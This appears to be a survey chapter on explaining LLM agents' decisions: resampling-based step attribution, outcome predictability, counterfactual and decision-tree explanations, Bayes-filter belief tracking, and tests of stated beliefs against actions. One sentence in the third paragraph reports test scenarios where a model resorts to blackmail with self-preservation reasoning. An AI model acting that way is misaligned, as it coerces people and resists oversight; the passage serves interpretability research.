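To estimate the first term, the developer keeps the step and resamples only what follows. To estimate the second, the developer restarts the run just before the step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures the importance of reasoning steps this way and calls the measure "advantage", a name from reinforcement learning.

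Suppose that the kettle agent refunds the right kettle in 60 of 100 runs restarted just before step 2, but in only 5 of 100 restarted just after it (these numbers are invented). Step 2 then has an effect of −55 percentage points. If the figure is still 5 in 100 just before the refund at step 4, the refund itself has an effect of only −5 points, even though it moved the money, because the agent was already very likely to refund the wrong kettle. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes how a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent chooses later.

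The same paper rejects the simpler method of deleting a step, because deletion leaves the model with a history it would not normally encounter. Editing the text by hand carries a similar risk. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) found that inserting text the model had not produced had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling. Resampling can also correct a reader's impression of which sentences matter. In test scenarios where a model resorts to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision, although many readers would take them for the motive.

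*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that resampling one step also resamples every random step after it, so a single rerun with a different ending is weak evidence that the step mattered. Steps can also share responsibility. The kettle agent could have avoided the error by asking the customer at step 2 or by heeding the courier's note at step 4, and testing one step at a time cannot properly divide the blame between them. The paper therefore applies Shapley values to steps, changing them in combination and averaging each step's contribution.

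Redundancy causes a different problem. A strong model evaluating a logical expression may reach the right answer from wherever the developer restarts it. Every step then has an effect near zero, even though the model had to work out the answer somehow.

Reruns can also be difficult to set up. The developer needs the exact instructions, tool descriptions and messages that the agent had at that point, which can't be restored from a summary of its reasoning. The reruns must also use a test copy of the payment system, because otherwise each one could send a real refund.

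### When the trajectory does not settle the outcome

Some outcomes depend on chance right up to the last step. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) found this in *Divergent Paths* while studying how well a run's actions and observations predict whether it succeeds. They collected 50 runs of each task from three models on three benchmarks. They converted each action and observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and trained predictors to tell successful runs from failed runs of the same task.

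The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random successful run above a random failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best predictors scored 0.93 to 0.95 on customer-service tasks and 0.88 to 0.95 on a benchmark of function calls. They scored only 0.78 to 0.87 on AgentClinic, where an agent playing a doctor questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis.

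To see why AgentClinic was harder, Gill and colleagues took 10 runs of each of 20 cases, removed the final diagnosis from each run and had the model produce a new one 10 times, for a total of 2,000 new diagnoses per model. They repeated the test with a fourth, stronger model.

| Model | Runs where all ten diagnoses were right or all were wrong | Runs where more than 20% but less than 80% were right | Highest possible AUROC |
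|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% | 0.99 |

The last column is the score of an ideal predictor that knows what share of each run's redrawn diagnoses were right. If that share is half, the interview and tests favour neither outcome, and the ideal predictor can only guess which diagnosis the agent gave. The true ceilings may be slightly lower than these scores, because each share is estimated from only ten draws, and random errors in the estimates make runs look more different from one another than they are.

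In about a third of GPT-5-mini's runs, the same interview often led to the right answer, so there is no basis for attributing a wrong diagnosis to a particular question. GPT-5.6-Terra seldom had this problem, so outcomes may become easier to explain as models become more consistent. The test redrew only the final turn, so it cannot show which earlier turns mattered most. The ceilings apply only to AgentClinic, because success in the other two benchmarks depends on the calls the agent made and the state it left the system in.

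Gill and colleagues also reran the AgentClinic cases without letting the agent order any tests. Depending on the model, 62% to 83% of cases showed no confirmed drop in success rate of more than ten percentage points, which suggests that the agents often relied on medical knowledge they already had. A trace full of test orders and results can therefore mislead readers about how the agent reached its diagnosis. Gill and colleagues excluded the cases without a confirmed drop when they scored the predictors.

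On the customer-service tasks, a version of their predictor designed for unfinished runs could predict the outcome of 45% of them before the end, with 84% accuracy. Adding the agent's reasoning text to its actions and observations did not improve prediction, though they could test this on only one model and one benchmark. These results show when an outcome becomes predictable, which may be well after the step that caused it.

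### Asking a simulator what would have happened

A developer can see from an effect of −55 points that step 2 mattered, but a customer or manager would want an explanation in words. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas et al., 2026) presents AXIS, a system that produces such explanations by experimenting in a simulator. The agents it explains are simulated vehicles steered by conventional planning algorithms, and the language model only investigates their behaviour and writes the explanations. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a language model could explain an LLM agent, and even less about how well it could explain itself.

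AXIS draws on a psychological theory that people select causes by imagining similar situations and picking out the factor that goes along with the event across them. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drinking more than the tree, because in similar situations crashes tend to happen when the driver is drunk and not when the driver is sober.

A user might ask why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. The language model receives a description of the scene and chooses whether to remove a vehicle, add one, make one perform a different manoeuvre, or look up what one was doing at a given moment. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the result as text, and the model drafts an explanation. This repeats until the model judges that it has enough information or reaches ten rounds, and then it writes a final answer.

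In the paper's example, the model removes vehicle 1, and vehicle 0 stays in its lane. The model then forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, which makes the drive slower and less safe. Vehicle 2 has no influence. The model concludes that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had cut in front of it. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave the fluent but wrong explanation that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

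The evaluation covered ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles and up to three questions each. In five scenarios, every driver behaved sensibly; in two, another driver behaved irrationally; and in three, something blocked the view of a vehicle. There were no human participants. Claude 3.5 rated how closely each explanation matched one written by the researchers, then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. The table shows each model's scores with and without AXIS.

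| Model writing the explanation | Correctness (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, Claude correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions, so the explanations that DeepSeek-R1 wrote with AXIS did not help it predict them, even though they scored well for correctness. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the explanations mentioned so many causes that they confused the evaluator.

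The correctness scores probably overstate AXIS's advantage. For each question, the researchers scored AXIS on the draft that Claude rated highest for correctness and preference combined, while the comparison model had no series of drafts to choose from. The prediction scores have standard errors of about ten percentage points, so chance could account for many of the differences.

The failures are perhaps more informative than the averages. When another driver behaved irrationally, the models mostly ignored it. They seemed to assume that everyone follows the rules of the road, so they never proposed an experiment in which someone broke them. When a building hid a vehicle, they either missed its influence or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. A simulator can run only the experiments that a model proposes. An investigator that assumed customers complain about their latest order would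 have the same problem with the kettle run.

### Putting a decision path into words

AXIS needs a simulator that can run every agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only examples of what the agent does in different states. The method first trains a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the agent. During training, both the agent and the tree act, so the tree also learns what the agent would do in situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to. To explain an action, the method follows the tree from the first test to that action and converts the tests along the way into text. A language model then uses this text, a description of the environment and some worked examples to write an explanation.

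The main test was a search-and-rescue game on a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed simple programmed policies. Under "Search" they explored every room first, under "Rescue" they dealt with rubble and victims as they found them, and under "Fixed" they ignored both and walked a set route.

Some moves fit both the Search and Rescue strategies. An engineer who walks east might be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room, but the decision path contains tests about one or the other. For ambiguous moves by Search agents, GPT-4 identified the strategy 90% of the time when given the decision path. It never did so when given sample states and actions or only the current state, because it assumed the agents were there to rescue people.

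Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. With decision paths, its accuracy was usually 80% to 90% under Search and Rescue, but it fell to 40% for Rescue agents about to complete a short-term goal, such as clearing rubble in the next move. The path covers only the tests behind the current action, so it contains little about what comes next once that action achieves the goal. In this situation GPT-4 did better with sample states and actions (75%) or with the current state alone (65%). Each figure comes from only 20 cases.

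Accuracy was also 40% for Fixed agents. Given sample states and actions, GPT-4 predicted these agents' behavior correctly 65% of the time but never gave the right reason. It noticed that the agent tended to move north and south but did not work out that the agent was following a set route. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has identified the agent's reason.

In the participant study, 29 people watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They predicted significantly better with decision-path explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on sample states and actions, or a plain printout of the path. The odds of a correct prediction were at least four times as high in each comparison, though the paper's main text and appendix match the odds ratios to the comparisons differently. Predictions were not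 significantly different with decision-path explanations and explanations by a human expert, but the study was too small to show that the two were equally good.

Participants' preferences did not match how much the explanations helped them. They rated explanations based on sample states and actions about as highly as decision-path explanations, although the former had helped them less with prediction. They also preferred the expert's explanations to the decision-path ones, although the study found no significant difference between the two in prediction. In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts.

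In an earlier version of the work, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the 40 participants (1,106 answers) did prefer decision-path explanations to those based on sample states and actions. They could see what the agent did next, which may have made wrong explanations easier to reject. Even so, invented facts made no significant difference to their choices, although half of the explanations based on sample states and actions contained some. In a smaller study, ten people could ask the language model follow-up questions. They found this helpful when the agent surprised them by exploring, but not when it went straight for the rubble and victims.

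It is unclear how much of this applies to LLM agents. The search-and-rescue agents choose from a few moves using a short list of facts, and the researchers could check each explanation against the programmed policy. An LLM agent reads pages of text, can write almost anything, and has no programmed policy to check explanations against. Zhang and colleagues also caution that an explanation fitted to behaviour afterwards may not describe how the agent decides.

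The kettle shop would face this problem even with thousands of recorded runs. If its system always lists orders from oldest to newest, a decision tree that picks the most recent order would fit the data exactly as well as one that picks the last order in the list. To tell which rule the agent follows, the developer would have to reverse some of the lists and run the agent again.

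## Computing and tracking an agent's beliefs

Reversing the order list would show which rule led the kettle agent to the £65 kettle, but not whether the agent had good reason to settle on either kettle at that point. That depends on how strongly the evidence favoured one of them, which a developer can calculate from estimates of how likely each observation is in each case.

### The Bayes filter

The standard calculation is the Bayes filter, which updates a belief state after every action and observation. It uses the POMDP's two sets of probabilities: the transition model T(s′ | s, a), which is the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and the observation model Z(o | s′, a), which is the chance of observing o in the new state. With b(s) as the current probability of state s, the filter first predicts where the action has taken the world:

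b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

It then corrects the prediction with the observation:

b_new(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) b̄(x)

The correction multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation is in that state. The division makes the results add up to 1.

In the kettle run, nothing the agent does changes which kettle cracked, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.5 for each. Suppose the courier's note is nine times as likely if the £40 kettle cracked as if the other one did. The correction step then gives the £40 kettle a probability of (0.5 × 9) / (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9, the figure given earlier.

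The prediction step matters when actions change the hidden state. A robot driving along a corridor has to update its belief about its position to account for its movement before it reads the next sign. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm omitted this step, which made the algorithm's beliefs wrong whenever the hidden state could change.

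Two numbers help to summarise a belief trajectory. Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is, and the Brier score measures how far it is from the truth:

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) ln b(s)

Brier(b) = Σₛ (b(s) − 1[s = s*])²

Here s* is the true state, and 1[s = s*] equals 1 for that state and 0 otherwise. With two states, entropy runs from 0 for certainty to 0.693 for an even split. The Brier score is 0 for certainty in the true state, 0.5 for an even split and 2 for certainty in the wrong state. A developer can compute entropy during a live run, but the Brier score requires knowing the true state, which usually limits it to tests. Low entropy does not mean that a belief is correct, since an agent that is certain about the wrong kettle has an entropy of 0 and a Brier score of 2.

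### The Tiger problem

A small puzzle from Kaelbling and colleagues' 1998 paper shows how a belief trajectory explains a choice. There is a tiger behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen. Listening costs 1, and the sensor names the correct side 85% of the time. The right door pays 10 and the wrong one costs 100. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth

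10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

on average. This is zero at p = 100/110, or about 0.91. The table follows an agent that hears the tiger on the left every time, when the tiger really is there.

| Readings so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Entropy | Brier score | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | −45 |
| One | 0.85 | 0.423 | 0.045 | −6.5 |
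| Two | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0.002 | +6.7 |
| Three | 0.995 | 0.034 | 0.000 | +9.4 |

The second reading takes the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

After one reading, the agent is probably right about the tiger, but opening a door is still a bad bet, so it should listen again. The second reading has a 74.5% chance of agreeing with the first, and otherwise it returns the belief to 0.50. If the agent keeps listening until one side leads by two readings and then opens the other door, its expected return from this point is about +5, after subtracting the points lost by listening. This assumes that the game ends when a door opens and that there is plenty of time. Listening can still be worthwhile after the belief passes the break-even point. At 0.97, waiting for a third reading is worth about one point more than opening at once, but at 0.995, waiting for a fourth is worth less than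 opening at once.

The action log of such a run would contain only "listen, listen, listen, open right". The belief trajectory shows why the agent listened each time. It also distinguishes two kinds of mistake that look identical in the log. An agent that opens a door after one reading may have overestimated the strength of its evidence, or it may have judged the evidence correctly and taken a bad risk. A developer would fix the first mistake by working on how the agent updates its beliefs, and the second by working on how it weighs the consequences of its actions.

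### Where an agent's belief can live

An ordinary LLM agent has no Bayes filter, so its belief remains implicit in the model's parameters and the text in its context, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Chattopadhayay and Halder object that histories that justify the same belief can read quite differently. In the Tiger problem, the readings left-left-right-left and right-left-left-left both support a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, but a language model may respond to them differently.

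A second option is to keep the belief in a short text that replaces the history. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to maintain such a text. The text contains the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available, and any earlier observations the model chose to keep. At each step, the model decides whether to keep the last observation, writes down the current stage, and picks an action.

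Across eight simulated environments, from household chores to Wordle, the resulting agent completed 81.0% of tasks in an average of 9.5 steps. An earlier agent that learned from the same recorded runs but read its full history completed 60.8% in 13.0 steps. The best previous agent completed 65.4%. The belief text probably accounts for less than half of this gain. Jiang and colleagues also trained a smaller model in stages on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With the full history, it completed 48.5% of tasks, and better example actions in the training data raised this to 84.5%. Replacing the history with the belief text then raised it to 90.0% and halved the text the model had to read.

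The PABU text is easy to read, but Jiang and colleagues state that it is not a probability estimate over hidden states. For the kettle agent, a line such as "order found" would look the same whether the probability of the £65 kettle was 0.5 or 1. If the model had not kept the courier's note, neither the agent nor a reader of its belief could recover it later. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) tries to preserve uncertainty by training one module to write the belief with probabilities in words and another to choose actions from it. Whether the stated probabilities determine the actions needs separate testing.

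The third option is to compute the belief outside the language model. Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine is a separate program that runs the Bayes filter and gives the model only the resulting probabilities and a fixed description of the task. The model never receives the earlier actions and observations.

| Where the belief lives | What a reader can inspect | What it requires | Main weakness |
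|---|---|---|---|
| In the history | The log, from which the reader must infer the belief | Nothing extra | The wording and order of the log may affect actions |
| In a text summary | The current stage and the saved facts | A model that has learned what to keep | Doubt is easily lost, and so are discarded facts |
| In a probability table | A probability for every state at every step | A list of states and accurate transition and observation models | A wrong model produces precise but wrong beliefs |

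The table makes the agent's choices easier to explain because it is the only information about the run that the model receives. Two runs that reach the same belief give the model the same input, and an auditor can read exactly what that input was. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that such an agent's choices depend on the history only through the belief, but not that the choices are good. Somebody also has to supply the probabilities. The kettle shop would need to estimate how often couriers note a crushed corner on parcels with broken contents and on parcels with unbroken contents. Customers can also raise problems that are missing from the list of states.

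### Testing the external table

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the idea with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 40 Tiger games. One version of the agent saw only the latest sensor reading. A second, the text tracker, also carried forward a belief in its own words. A third saw only the filter's probabilities. Each game seems to have started with a free reading, and it ended when the agent opened a door.

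| | Latest reading only | Text tracker | Probability table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right door | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Times it chose to listen, per game | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Mean return (95% interval) | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) | 3.1 (−4.4 to 8.2) |
| Mean Brier score | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.234 |

The first two versions immediately opened a door at a belief of 0.85, where opening one loses 6.5 on average. The version with the table usually listened again. A player who always waited for a lead of two readings would listen about 1.7 more times per game and choose correctly 97% of the time, so the model's play with the table was close to that rule.

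In another test, the researchers switched off the filter's correction step, so the belief stayed at 0.50 whatever the sensor reported. The agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games. The flat belief trajectory shows that the language model behaved sensibly and the filter was at fault, although the actions alone would make the agent seem far too cautious.

The table's advantage is less certain than 95% against 80% suggests. When the researchers reran the table version on 25 of the games, it chose the right door in 21 (84%) and had a mean return of −9.2. It failed in four of these games, compared with at most two the first time. The paper states that only the table version's return interval excludes zero, but its results table gives that interval as −4.4 to 8.2, which includes zero.

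Chattopadhayay and Halder also ran only part of their planned protocol. They had planned 300 games with three repetitions each, six comparison methods, ten variations of the design and a second language model. Because of cost, they ran 40 games once each, with three comparison methods (including the engine itself), three variations and no second model. They did not run the ReAct agent, which reasons over its full history as most LLM agents do, so the results do not show that the table is better than that approach.

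The text tracker's Brier score probably reflects how the researchers extracted its beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves. Their program searched the model's text for a figure for each state and recorded an even split if it could not read them. The score of exactly 0.500 and average entropy of exactly 0.693 mean that every recorded belief was an even split. Yet the tracker chose the right door 80% of the time, while an agent with no idea where the tiger was would have done so about half the time. The Brier scores therefore do not show that the tracker's beliefs were worse, although its decision to open at once was clearly a poor one.

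The second task was a simulated attack on a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, which makes 64 possible states. The text tracker had the highest mean return (7.9, compared with −2.8 for the table version and −5.4 for the latest reading alone), but the intervals overlapped so much that the order means little. The text tracker also had a better Brier score than the table version, 0.78 against 0.91. The table version broke into slightly more machines on average, 2.5 against 2.45. Nothing the agent did in this simulation could change a machine's state, so the task did not test the prediction step.

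### Belief inertia

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong et al., 2026) uses belief trajectories to study a common error in simulated household tasks. For example, an agent sees a knife on a table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and searches for one. The researchers collected 100 such cases from ALFWorld, using one agent trained on example runs and one trained with rewards (reinforcement learning).

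To elicit the agent's belief about the fact it had overlooked, they added a yes-or-no question to the history, such as whether the key was in the box. They did not let the model write an answer. They measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" as its next word:

score = ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)

where ℓ is the model's raw score for each word. From this they subtracted the score for the same question without any history, because some questions invite a "yes" whatever has happened. They then reversed the sign if the true answer was "no". A positive result means that the model leans towards the truth. Its size indicates confidence, but it is not a probability.

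They asked at three moments, which closely match the stages of a Bayes filter. Before the action, the score was close to zero, so the agent had no firm view. After the action but before its result arrived, the agent leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The result should have corrected this, but it moved the score only slightly in the right direction, and the average stayed negative for both agents. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

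The 100 cases were selected because the agent's reasoning ignored the observation, so a wrong belief afterwards is unsurprising, and the sample cannot show how common the problem is. It is more informative that the wrong belief formed when the agent acted, before it had seen the observation. The agents seem to have assumed a result and then kept believing it. The kettle agent did something similar when it settled on the latest order at step 2 and passed over the courier's note at step 4.

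To test their causal explanation, Wang and colleagues added a description of the simulation's true state to the history. The scores became positive and the agents completed more of the tasks. This supports the explanation, but the description may have contained other useful facts and so changed more than one belief.

Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write down what it expects from its last action, compare this with the observation, and then rewrite its belief. In the paper's formula, the model already has the new observation when it writes the estimate, so the estimate is not a true prediction. The procedure still turned the scores on the 100 cases positive. It raised success by an average of 10.4 percentage points when the researchers trained small models to use it, and by 3.3 points when they only added it to a larger model's instructions. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks,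 the larger model completed 49.8% with the procedure and 46.3% when told to reflect several times instead. The repeated reflection used more text, so extra reasoning alone does not account for the gain.

### Information self-locking

An agent can also fail to learn because it never asks anything useful. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, studied how this develops during training. They separately measured how well the agent chose actions that bring in information and how well it updated its beliefs with the answers.

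In one of their tasks, the agent must work out what a user values by asking the user to compare pairs of items. A question counts as informative if each item is better than the other in some respect, because otherwise the answer is obvious. In another task, MediQ, an agent questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. They measure questioning by the number of new clinical facts in the patient's answers, and updating by how far the agent's score for the correct diagnosis pulls ahead of its score for the strongest rival.

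The researchers trained agents with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Rewards rose, but the agents' questions did not become more informative and their belief updating improved only slightly. To find out why, they kept the agents' questions and the answers the same but gave them to a better updater, either a fixed rule or a stronger model. Informative questions were then much more strongly correlated with higher rewards. With the agents' own weak updating, an informative question often led to no reward, so training did little to reinforce asking one.

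Zou and colleagues also derive a limit on how fast such an agent can improve. Let I be the amount by which an ideal Bayesian updater, given the answers to the agent's questions, would raise its probability for the truth. Let C be the total of all the upward moves in the agent's own probability for the truth. Under the paper's assumptions, when both are small, one training step of size η can raise them by at most about

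gain in I ≤ η α C

gain in C ≤ η (β₁ I + β₂ C)

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. If the agent hardly updates its beliefs, its questions hardly improve, and if it also asks uninformative questions, its updating has little to improve from. Zou and colleagues call this trap information self-locking.

A simple intervention in MediQ shows the effect on a finished agent. The researchers replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown".

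| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the patient's answers | 41.25 | 61.00 |
| Score with every answer replaced | 30.50 | 55.50 |
| Drop | 10.75 | 5.50 |
| Consistency with the agent's first judgement | 78.7 | 92.8 |

The trained agent gave better diagnoses but relied about half as much on the patient's answers, and it was more likely to keep its initial opinion. Some of this could be reasonable, since an agent that learns more from the initial case description needs the answers less. But, as with the test orders in AgentClinic, the questions in the transcript can mislead a reader into thinking the answers mattered. A belief trajectory that barely moves after each answer would show that they had little effect.

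The proposed fix, AReW, gives extra credit during training to steps that bring in new evidence or move the belief towards the truth, and takes credit away from steps that do the opposite. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 18.3 to 80.3 on a version of the preference task and from 50.5 to 61.3 on MediQ. Ordinary training reached 61 in the "Unknown" test, so the runs there evidently differed. When the researchers reversed 10% of the credit signals at random, the preference score fell to 40.0, but with 20% reversed it was 65.0. This suggests that results vary considerably between training runs, so the exact gains may not be reliable.

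### Forecasts of future states

In part of the literature on explainable reinforcement learning, "belief" has a different meaning and can refer to what an agent expects to happen later. In the Tiger problem, an agent that always waits for a lead of two readings has a belief of 0.50 that the tiger is on the left before the first reading, but its chance of eventually finding the treasure is already 97%. The two numbers differ because the belief is about the present and depends on the evidence, while the chance of success also depends on what the agent will do next. The prediction step of a Bayes filter is not a forecast in this sense, because it only estimates the state that the latest action has already produced.

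In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) explain an agent's actions by what the agent expects to happen. Many reinforcement-learning agents choose actions by their value Q(s, a), the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. We can't tell from this value how the agent expects to get that reward. For example, if two routes both lead to a reward of 2, they have the same value, whichever one the agent intends to take. Yau and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no method can reliably recover the expected route from the values after training.

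Their solution is to record more during training. Whenever the agent updates a value, it also updates a "belief map" H(s, a), which holds the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less if the agent discounts later rewards. If both start at zero and the agent stores its values in a simple table, the two always agree:

Q(s, a) = Σₓ H(s, a)[x] R(x)

where x runs over combinations of state and action, and R(x) is the reward for each. Multiplying expected visits by rewards gives back the value, so the map shows which future events make an action look good.

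In blackjack, the map showed that an agent holding 10 against a dealer's 7 expected to keep drawing cards until it had a high total, most often 20. Another agent, trained on too little data, stopped drawing too early, and its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust. In a game where a taxi collects a passenger, the map showed several possible routes at first, then only one as the taxi approached its goal.

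A more direct method is to simulate the future. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) simulates the most likely path under the agent's policy and under an alternative that the user asks about, and lists the consequences that appear on only one path. If a manager wanted to know why the kettle agent had not asked the customer, the list might show an immediate refund on the agent's path and a one-message delay on the alternative. Simulations and belief maps can disagree, because a simulation shows what the agent would do now, whereas a belief map shows what it learned to expect during training. Yau and colleagues found this mismatch in a pole-balancing task where the agent saw only a coarse version of the pole's position.

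Forecasts are an established type of explanation for conventional agents. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them as "future prediction". Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, groups forecasts under "expected outcomes", which can be future states, rewards, actions or whole sequences. One method it describes reports the agent's probability of reaching its goal and how many steps it will need.

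These methods do not transfer easily to LLM agents. Belief maps work best when there are few enough states to list, the guarantee of agreement does not hold for neural networks, and the agent has to record the map while learning. A developer could ask an LLM agent for a forecast, but an accurate forecast would not show that the agent had understood the situation. The kettle agent could have correctly predicted that the customer would receive £65 and that the case would close, and still been wrong about which kettle had cracked.

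## Testing whether stated beliefs guide actions

Most agents don't keep a table of probabilities, so a developer who wants to know what an agent believed usually has to ask the model, as TriEx does with beliefs about opponents. Suppose the developer copies the kettle run up to step 2, asks how likely it is that the £65 kettle cracked, and gets the answer 0.5. In the real run, the agent then refunded that kettle without checking. It may have acted on that belief, since an agent that values speed far above accuracy might issue a refund at even odds. Or the answer may be a sensible-looking number that had nothing to do with the refund. One decision isn't enough to tell which, because almost any choice makes sense at almost any probability under some weighting of delays and errors. Researchers therefore compare stated beliefs with decisions over hundreds of cases.

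### The conditional independence test

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that works without knowing how the agent weighs costs. If the stated probability contains everything the agent knows about an outcome, its action should carry no further information about that outcome. In symbols,

A ⊥ θ | p

which means that, for every action the agent might take,

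P(θ = 1 | p, A) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Here θ is the true outcome (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not), p is the model's stated probability of illness, and A is the action it takes.

The test applies to a wide class of "near-rational" agents. These agents may have any preferences over outcomes and may choose partly at random, but the details of a case affect their choices only through their beliefs. If such an agent assigns two patients the same probability of illness, it is equally likely to treat either one, whether or not they are ill. Among patients assigned the same probability, illness should therefore be equally common in those the agent treats and those it doesn't.

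In the following invented case, an agent assigns a 30% probability of illness to each of 200 patients.

| | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Not treated | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The agent's stated probability of 30% is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the patients are ill. But the agent treated most of the ill patients and few of the healthy ones, so its decisions used information that this probability did not reflect.

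We can also measure the gap. Someone who predicts 0.3 for every patient has a mean squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Someone who also sees the agent's action can predict 0.6 for treated patients and 0.1 for the others, which lowers the error by 29%, to 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15.

The tester needs to know the true outcomes, and the action must not change them. If "ill" meant ill a month later, successful treatment would create a link between action and outcome unrelated to hidden knowledge. The kettle shop could run the test on old complaints, since a refund does not change which kettle cracked.

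### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks used real patient data, and the other two used probability models built by a pediatrician. They ran 200 cases per task, five times each. The model stated a probability in one conversation and decided in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so neither answer could influence the other.

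A statistical test rejected independence for all 16 combinations of model and task. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained one predictor of the true outcome on the stated probability alone and another on both the probability and the action.

| Model | Average reduction in error from knowing the action | Range across the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 4.9% | 0.9% to 9.9% |
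| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −3.5% to 22.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 6.2% | −0.1% to 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 5.0% to about 30% |

For the stronger models, the stated probability thus contained most of the information their actions revealed, but less of it for heart disease, where the average reduction was 16%. These estimates are rough, and only eight of the 16 reductions had a 95% interval entirely above zero. For DeepSeek-R1 on infant crying, knowing the action made predictions slightly worse, even though the statistical test had found a clear link.

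Miscalibration does not seem to explain the failures. When the researchers rescaled the stated probabilities to match actual rates of illness, the measured link grew in 15 of the 16 combinations. The rescaling method can merge neighbouring values, so it may have discarded some information.

Random variation in the answers is harder to rule out. The models' answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. Suppose an agent believes one patient has a 40% chance of being ill and another has a 20% chance, but it happens to report 30% for both. If it acts on its beliefs, its actions will predict illness better than its reports do. A noisy report of a real belief can therefore fail the test in the same way as a report that omits what the agent knows.

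### Other checks on stated beliefs

An agent could pass the independence test by stating random numbers and acting at random. Yamin and colleagues therefore also tested whether actions change with beliefs. As the stated probability rises from p to p′, choices should shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill:

Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′) dₐ

where qₐ(p) is how often the agent chooses action a at probability p, and dₐ is how much more that action is worth when the patient is ill than when not. Since the agent's values are unknown, the researchers looked for any values of dₐ that would satisfy the condition. Nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction. Six were borderline, including all four for diabetes, and Llama 4 Scout violated the condition on fever.

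They also told the models that squared error would determine their score, which should not change a belief about a patient. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did between repetitions of the ordinary question. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed by 22 percentage points (root mean square), more than twice their usual variation.

Another test compared the stated probabilities with each other:

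P(ill | x) = Σⱼ P(ill | x, zⱼ) P(zⱼ | x)

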